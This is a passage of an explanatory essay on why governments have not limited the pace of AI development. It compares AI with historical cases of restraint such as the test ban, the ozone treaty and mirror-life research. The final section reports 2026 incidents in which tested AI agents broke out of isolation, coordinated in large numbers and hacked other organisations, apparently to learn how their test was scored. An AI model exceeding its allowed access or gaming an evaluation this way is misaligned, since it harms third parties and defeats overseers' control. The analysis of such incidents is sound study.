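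The plan does acknowledge that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks such as cyberattacks, in a section on federal testing that Bullock (2025) welcomed in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. But a government that expects AI to help attackers will want to stay ahead of them, whereas one that expects to lose control of its own AI has a reason to slow down. The plan shows no sign of the deadly fear that Vinge imagined, so American policy in 2025 provides little evidence about whether he was right.

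The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, continued in the same direction. Adoption and economic development replaced safety as the organising theme, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). According to the declaration, understanding "the potential security aspects remains important" (Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*). Companies accepted two more voluntary commitments (Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The United States signed this time, a day after the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Aletihad, 2026).

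Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) judged the move away from existential risk in Paris "all to the good", because researchers and money are limited and other harms are more urgent. This judgment depended partly on a forecast of AI progress. The article found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and it cited a survey in which 76 percent of 475 researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. The following year, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. Brookings, which discloses that Meta is a donor, had also accepted that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence. Its advice to wait works only if governments recognize in time when those measures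 are needed.

### The call for a ban

The Future of Life Institute published a second appeal on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, it set conditions for lifting the halt instead of a date. By August 2026 it had about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

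The early signatories were politically diverse. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and evangelical leaders. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not among the early signatories. All three had signed the 2023 extinction sentence, which called for treating the risk as a priority, but signing this time would have meant asking governments to forbid something their companies were working towards.

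The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 percent supported the existing, unregulated development, but that doesn't mean everyone else opposed a race, since some may have wanted light rules or had no opinion.

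Governments did not adopt the ban. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted on the day of the petition's release that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's previous letter.

### What the laws demand

Legislators were busier than the summits suggest. The table covers four measures that apply to the developers of the most powerful models.

| Measure | Status | Main duties | Power to keep a dangerous model off the market |
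|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Yes, within the EU |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Safety plan, means of full shutdown, outside audits | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | No |
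| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its preamble lists loss of control among the risks that developers should consider. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model. But the Act mostly doesn't cover research and development until a company puts a product on the market, so a company could build a superintelligence in its own laboratory with little restriction under the Act. In July 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028.

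SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and barred developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic decided after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it judged models by their size, although small models can be dangerous too, and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

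A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. It doesn't require outside audits or ban the release of dangerous models, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. As in California, legislators in New York first passed a stricter bill. Their original RAISE Act banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of the final law, which kept the duty to disclose.

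Illinois followed with SB 315, which likewise sets no limit on speed. None of these laws caps the computing power a developer may use or makes it wait for safety research to catch up. Testing and paperwork may delay a release by some weeks as a side effect, but a company can keep training its next model in the meantime.

Disclosure can still matter, because companies can learn something about what their rivals are doing from published frameworks and incident reports. But these documents don't show how fast a rival is advancing, which is what the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model most need to know.

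### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The firmest commitment on the pace of AI development had come from a company, Anthropic, which pledged in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It removed the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

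Critics can reasonably say that the promise lasted only until keeping it might hurt the company. Anthropic was also one of the sixteen companies in Seoul, so its retreat casts doubt on the other voluntary limits. But the new condition is close to what Roussel and colleagues would predict for a self-interested developer. In their model, a state far ahead of a racing rival should pause at a much lower level of fear than a state level with its rival. So a company that expects its rivals to continue may drop a promise to stop alone even if it is as afraid as before.

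### Investment as a measure of pace

Spending by the largest technology companies suggests that the warnings have not slowed the industry much. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four companies' capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025 and that they plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77 percent. Most of the increase pays for data centres and their chips. The 2026 figure is about 2.4 percent of American GDP, more than twice the 1 percent a year that Jones thinks the country should usually spend on reducing AI's existential risk.

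These totals are a rough guide to pace. They include ordinary cloud computing, and a data centre used to answer customers' questions does not necessarily speed up the next model. Nobody can check whether spending would have risen even faster without the warnings. Still, companies that expected governments to impose a long halt would hardly have made plans on this scale.

### Worry without priority

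Elected politicians didn't slow AI down, although American polls had shown majorities in favour of doing so since 2023. One reason is that the issue had low salience, meaning that people ranked it low among important problems even if they said it worried them when asked. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 percent were concerned about losing control of AI, but people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

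Politicians lose few votes by ignoring a worry of this kind. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that officials and organised interests largely decide policy when the public pays little attention to an issue. In the survey, men and better-off people were more optimistic about AI, and those groups tend to have more political influence.

The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presented the same survey with the claim that the public "is ready to mobilize". AI's low ranking is a reason to be cautious about that claim, but it may also understate concern, because someone who fears that AI will take their job may have ranked unemployment near the top. If so, public concern about AI could grow without doing much to prevent extinction. Politicians who respond to such worries will pass laws about jobs or about children and chatbots, the themes that did best in the message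 tests described earlier.

AI seems to have become a more prominent public concern since then. In a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*). Seismic's survey asked a different question in a different set of countries, so the two surveys can't show how large the rise was.

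### Companies with billions at stake

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot to lose organises more readily than a large group whose members each have little to gain. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a safety programme worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion in total. If the programme cost five companies $2 billion each in profit (an invented figure), the country would gain more than three times what the companies lost. But each company would have good reason to spend tens of millions of dollars fighting the programme, while few citizens would spend a weekend campaigning for a $100 benefit.

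In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Trippenbach and colleagues compare such funds to those of the cryptocurrency industry, which had used campaign money to win friendlier treatment.

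Money does not always decide the outcome, and the industry isn't united. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies wanted the ban. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation the same month. Lobbying probably explains why particular clauses disappeared from the state laws better than it explains why no government proposed limiting the pace of AI development.

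### Why prevention wins few votes

Politicians who prevent a disaster may get no credit, because voters never see the disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American counties' votes in presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Politicians therefore had an incentive to neglect preparedness, even though it was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $15 in later damage.

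Even sensible voters may reward disaster relief more than prevention, because they can see whether help arrives after a flood but can't easily tell whether a new flood barrier was necessary if their street stays dry. If a president slowed AI down and nothing terrible happened, critics could point to lost growth and delayed medicines, and the president could never prove that the policy had saved anyone. The incentive to prevent extinction is weaker still, because no voters would be left to punish a government that failed.

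Short terms of office add to the problem when the danger lies beyond the next election. They explain less when the danger is expected earlier. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s can leave it to a later president, but several heads of AI companies expected it much sooner. Voters' shortsightedness also cannot be the full explanation, since legislators in Brussels, California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk before any catastrophe.

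Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, discussed several of these obstacles together in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In the familiar tragedy of the commons, people overuse something they share, such as a fishery. The damage is visible and recurs, so societies can learn to manage it. Wiener used "tragedy of the uncommons" for the neglect of catastrophes so rare that nobody learns from experience. He argued that this happens because people can't recall an example, they grow numb to mass death, and the law can't deter those responsible.

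Courts usually discourage carelessness by making people pay for the harm they cause. A company that caused human extinction would never face a court, and even a far smaller disaster could cost more than the company owns. Laws on existential risk therefore have to take effect before the harm, by requiring tests or permission to proceed, but the American state laws lost the power to refuse permission.

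Wiener also expected experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public usually worries more about dangers people have lived through. The surveys described earlier don't fully match this expectation, since most Americans say they are concerned and many AI researchers think the public's fears are mistaken. But the public has not treated the risk as a priority, which Wiener's account can still explain. He also thought some precautions could be unwise, because a measure against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

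### Rivalry with China

Opponents of restraint can argue that somebody else will take the lead, without denying the danger. The American Enterprise Institute, which Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The argument gained force in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Trump called the release a wake-up call.

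Rivalry alone can't explain the turn in policy, though. The United States and China were already rivals in November 2023, when both endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and China later signed the Paris statement that the United States rejected. By then, the American government and its view of regulation had changed. Rivalry also doesn't explain why Washington did so little to find out whether Beijing would accept a limit that applied to both, since a government that saw the race as a coordination game would have had strong reason to ask.

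### Whether three years is slow

The record looks better when compared with how governments usually treat new technologies. Britain held a summit on catastrophic risk less than a year after ChatGPT's release brought the subject to wide attention. By early 2026, several countries had public institutes testing advanced models, an international panel of scientists was reporting on the danger, and the EU and two large American states had laws that name catastrophic risk. Even Aguirre, who thought it far too little, applauded the "flurry of regulatory activity" in the first year after his institute's letter.

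Several of these gains did not last. President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government was in force for less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it, soon after taking office in January 2025. Whether governments acted quickly enough also depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it is decades away, they started early and could strengthen weak laws as they learned more. But if it is only a few years away, they spent much of the available time on rules that let companies decide how fast to develop AI.

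## Earlier technologies that threatened catastrophe

Scientists and governments have gone ahead with some technologies they feared might cause a catastrophe and given up others. Comparing these decisions helps show what is needed, besides fear, to stop a technology.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

The closest parallel to superintelligence dates from 1942, when physicists were starting work on the American atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The heat from that fusion would cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became the project's scientific director, discussed this with his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that the two men thought they needed further experiments to rule out such a fire.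 They went ahead anyway because they feared that Germany was building a bomb too, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Such a fire can spread only if the air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Teller and two colleagues wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, and still found that the air would always lose energy faster than it gained energy. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments appear in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, says that the losses were always at least about 1.6 times the gains. The margin was that narrow only at tens of billions of degrees, about a thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

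The best-known figure for the risk they would accept comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck as putting his limit at three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive when he made the decision, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton reportedly went ahead because the calculated risk was slightly lower.

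There are good reasons to doubt this account. Buck published it fourteen years after the test, and later writers have garbled it. Horgan, for example, gives the odds as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. The 1946 report contains a safety margin but no probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could have derived a probability from that margin. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that the idea was "absolute nonsense" and that Compton had never seen his calculations.

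But Bethe may have been too dismissive. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the question and played down the doubts of 1945. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein points out that the 1946 report ends by calling further work "highly desirable". In 1951 Teller asked another group to repeat the calculation before the first hydrogen bomb test.

The physicists exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945, although nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Germany, the rival that had made Compton and Oppenheimer hurry, had surrendered two months earlier. Even so, the case gives Vinge little support, because fear had led the physicists to do a calculation that convinced most of them there was no danger. AI developers can't settle their question in the same way, since no equation gives the point at which people would lose control of a machine.

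A calculation can also be wrong. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, objected in 1946 that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what happens "when we push far into new territory". In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, that they expected to explode with a force of about 6 megatons of TNT. It reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium inside would add almost nothing to the explosion. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a safety calculation contains an error, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it does. However small the calculated risk, the overall risk is then at least one in 10,000, more than thirty times Compton's reported limit.

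### The Baruch Plan and the test ban

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. The plan included inspectors, and no country could veto its penalties. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls later.

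Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no way to check whether the Soviets were secretly building bombs. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan went no further. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one in 1949.

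The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was much less ambitious. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground and build as many weapons as they liked.

Fallout helps explain why this treaty succeeded. Radioactive ash from the Bravo test fell on the inhabitants of nearby islands and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in milk and in children's teeth. People now had reason to worry about what their children were drinking, as well as about a future war. The three powers stopped testing voluntarily in November 1958, almost four years before the Cuban missile crisis, so they didn't need to come close to nuclear war before showing some restraint. The Soviet Union started testing again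 in 1961, and the others followed.

The Cuban missile crisis probably explains the timing of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The crisis brought President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, close to war in October 1962, and both then showed more interest in an agreement. Their negotiators finished the treaty the following July in less than two weeks.

They could finish so quickly because they left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests by their radioactive debris, without entering its territory. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes research suggesting that fallout from the first American hydrogen bomb test even revealed the key idea behind the weapon to Soviet scientists. An underground test, however, was easy to mistake for an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to check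 for such tests, the Soviets would accept no more than three, and the negotiators gave up on a complete ban.

It is hard to tell whether the treaty allowed underground tests because they produced little fallout or because they were hard to detect. Fear of annihilation had also grown since 1946, because by 1963 both sides had hydrogen bombs. But the protests faded after the treaty, even though the danger of nuclear war remained and the number of nuclear weapons roughly doubled by 1986. This suggests that fear of fallout had moved the public more than fear of annihilation. The treaty also restricted its members little, since they could keep testing underground. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

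### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further by banning a whole class of weapons. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. Germs act slowly and spread unpredictably, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. It also stood to gain if poorer countries gave up a weapon they could afford.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

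Most countries have kept to the convention, so it has probably made the world safer. But agreeing that these weapons were abhorrent did not stop one powerful member, the Soviet Union, from making them. It thought it could hide them and feared that its rival was doing the same. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites this as the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people consider unethical.

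### The ozone treaty

The most successful case concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other countries did less. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by about a third. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. They signed before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

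The US government's own analysis found that cutting CFCs would be worth many times the cost even if no other country did the same, so the United States didn't face a prisoner's dilemma and didn't need to trust other countries. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from them and expected to sell the replacements. Poorer countries received money to help them switch, and the treaty's trade restrictions made it costly to stay out.

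Scientists could also detect violations. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Governments never knew exactly how much CFC the atmosphere could tolerate, and that kind of uncertainty ruined cooperation in the threshold experiments. But each cut reduced the damage a little, and the cuts were cheap.

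### Scientists who stopped their own work

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. They feared the experiments could create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. For example, riskier work required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

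The pause lasted only about seven months, and most research continued afterwards. Few companies had money at stake yet, and public agencies could enforce the rules by refusing to fund anyone who broke them. The feared epidemics never happened, and American authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. Some of those involved later thought they had exaggerated the danger. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can pause research to make it safer, but not that they would abandon it.

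In research on mirror life, scientists gave up a goal altogether. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

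Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were giving up their own work. Kate Adamala and John Glass had begun developing a mirror cell in about 2018. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who rarely call for a ban. They would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which could be used to make longer-lasting drugs.

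Earlier warnings about mirror life had achieved little. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) pointed out that a letter in *Science* had raised the danger in 1992 and that *Wired* had mentioned it in 2010. Yet the EU, the United States and China all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus. In 2024 the people best able to build a mirror cell studied the danger themselves in a 299-page technical report and changed their minds.

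Their call led researchers to meet in Paris, Manchester and the United States in 2025. More than 125 people attended one of the meetings, where they discussed how to govern the research rather than whether it should ever happen, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), a Russian-language news article, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned of potentially catastrophic consequences. It adds that RAND proposed a strategy in July to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and that experts met again in Singapore in September.

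Nobody is known to be trying to build a mirror bacterium now. But the restraint is voluntary and has not been seriously tested, because the scientists thought the technology was at least ten years away. It is also unclear how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. British government advisers noted that its reversed molecules might make infecting ordinary cells harder.

### What separates the successes from the failures

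The table compares these cases with superintelligence.

| Case | Nearness of the harm | Number of actors | Ease of detection | Benefit given up | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1945 | Immediate, if real | One project | Hard for outsiders | A weapon in wartime | None | Test went ahead |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | In a future war | Two main powers | Hard without inspectors | All nuclear weapons | None | Failed |
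| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout already present | Three nuclear powers, joined by over 100 other states; France and China refused | Easy above ground | Atmospheric tests | Underground tests | Members complied |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | In a future war | Many states | Hard | Weapons of doubtful use | Other weapons | Most complied, Soviet Union cheated |
| Ozone, 1987 | Damage already measured | Few producers, many users | Easy | Cheap chemicals | Available or expected | Nearly complete phase-out |
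| Asilomar, 1974–75 | Possible at once | Small field | Moderate, through funders | Some months of research | Safer bacteria | Short pause, then rules |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | At least ten years away | Very few laboratories | Moderate | A scientific goal | Mirror molecules | No known projects |
| Superintelligence | Disputed | Few leading companies | Partial | Very large | Less capable AI | No binding limit on pace |

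The clearest difference between these cases is how much people had to give up. They accepted restraint when the forbidden activity was worth little to them or when a substitute could do most of the same job, and reliable detection then made cheating harder. How near the harm was doesn't explain the results, since it was already visible in the ozone case and at least a decade away for mirror life. Severity explains them even less. The test went ahead in the only case where people calculated whether everyone might die, while the most successful treaty dealt mainly with skin cancer.

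This is only a pattern across a few cases, and several of the conditions tend to occur together. The successes could also share a cause that the table leaves out, such as governments' trust in scientists.

### How common restraint is

Vinge thought a technology that offered a large advantage was bound to arrive. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, questions this view in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He lists dozens of technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, similarly argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that economic forces are weaker than people think. For example, American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s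 to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Almost nobody has tried to clone a human, even though no binding worldwide agreement forbids it.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint and says many need much more analysis. A list of abandoned technologies can't show how often people abandon them, and some entries may not be examples of restraint. For example, Maas suggests electric cars lost out around 1910 partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation.

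He answers the objection by arguing that memory is biased in the other direction. The weapons that countries built are well known, while the ones they cancelled are mostly forgotten. People also tend to assume afterwards that a cancelled technology would never have worked.

It is fairer to count how many of all the attempts at one technology succeeded. Maas estimates that countries have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Ten countries have built a bomb, so about seven in ten programmes ended without one. That is impressive, but it would not be enough for superintelligence if a single careless developer could cause a disaster.

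Attempts at restraint have also failed, as with the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer unanimously advised the American government against a crash programme to build it, and most members wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide". President Truman approved the work three months later. The Soviet Union had recently tested its first atomic bomb, and he feared that it would build a hydrogen bomb too. These are the conditions Vinge described, and his prediction was right in this case.

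Critics also object that AI's benefits are far larger than anything people have given up before, but who receives the benefits may matter more than their size. AI Impacts estimates that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits by limiting global warming, for about a thousandth of that amount. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked most experiments. But while an AI company can charge its customers directly, no company could have collected most of the money from reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts calls this inability to collect the money the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

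Grace replies that a machine likely to destroy the world is worthless to whoever builds it, so there is no economic pressure to build it. That is true only for builders who think disaster is likely, since those who think it unlikely still expect to profit.

### Which conditions AI meets

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* names five conditions behind the halt to work on mirror life. Researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the community was small, no state had staked its position on being first to develop it, and the pioneers were willing to stop. AI clearly fails the conditions on commercial money and state rivalry. AI researchers also disagree about the danger. Some pioneers, such as Yoshua Bengio, have called for restraint, but others have not, and thousands of people can continue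 the work without them. AI comes closest to meeting the condition of a small community, because the number of companies at the frontier is still small.

Mint's claim that all five conditions had to hold at once is too strong, because we can't tell from one success which of them were necessary. The test ban succeeded between rival states that had staked a great deal on nuclear weapons. The equivalent for AI would be to limit the most dangerous step and leave companies free to sell everything else.

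Such a limit would be easier to agree on if less capable systems could provide most of the benefits, as underground tests did for weapons designers. A system that designs drugs doesn't have to surpass people in nearly every field. But nobody knows where to set the limit, and customers pay most for the most capable general systems. Research towards mirror life offered no products to sell along the way, whereas revenue from each step towards superintelligence can fund the next. Maas lists the absence of profitable intermediate steps among the features that made restraint easier in the past and are mostly missing from AI.

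The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. But AI Impacts points out that it may be difficult to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine, and better algorithms are not visible from outside. A ban on large training runs would therefore be harder to check than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, but probably easier than a ban on biological weapons, which a small laboratory can make.

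Superintelligence is in one way easier to regulate than nuclear weapons were, because no one has built it yet. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than its spread, since other countries can copy a technology once someone has shown that it works. By the time the Baruch Plan failed, everyone knew an atomic bomb was possible.

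Visible harm is the condition most likely to change quickly. Fallout and the ozone hole each gave people measurable evidence of a danger that had been forecast, and no AI system had produced comparable evidence before the summer of 2026.

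## What changed after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's systems. People who had warned about losing control of AI could now point to a real incident.

### Focusing events

Governments often neglect a danger for years and then act within months of a disaster. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), also applied the term to events that do little damage but reveal that much greater damage is possible. One of his cases was the Exxon Valdez spill of March 1989. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a comprehensive law in August 1990.

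How governments respond to a disaster depends on which proposals already exist. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that policy changes when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called this a policy window and thought it usually closes quickly, which leaves officials little time to devise anything new. He also thought that a disaster rarely has much effect unless it confirms a worry people already had.

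Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a visible failure will lead companies and governments to act where arguments had not, and that they will adopt measures someone had already drafted. Those measures seem likely to address the specific failure, so a break-in would probably lead to better computer security rather than a ban on superintelligence.

Stricter proposals already existed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and check that members complied. On 9 July 2026, two days before the break-in began, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

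### From Claude Mythos to Hugging Face

Anthropic had already restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos, in April 2026, saying it was too powerful and dangerous to release to the public, according to a CBS News clip in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. A restricted release gives up some revenue but doesn't slow research. By June, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of a successor, Mythos 5.

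The US government still saw falling behind as the greater danger. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. The agents had also broken into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

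METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, even though OpenAI believed it had isolated them from each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

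On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

People who fear extinction can see these incidents as a small loss of control, because the agents pursued a goal in a way their developers neither wanted nor noticed at the time. A sceptic can reply that companies had secured their tests badly, that no one is known to have died, and that people stopped the agents once they found out. Both descriptions fit the facts. The incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably contain their systems, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would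 do.

The incidents were also unusual focusing events. An oil spill produces pictures of dying birds, but most people would not have noticed a break-in at Hugging Face if nobody had reported it. The companies were the first to understand what had happened and the first to react.

### The companies pause

On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each project before letting it restart.

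For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs continued.

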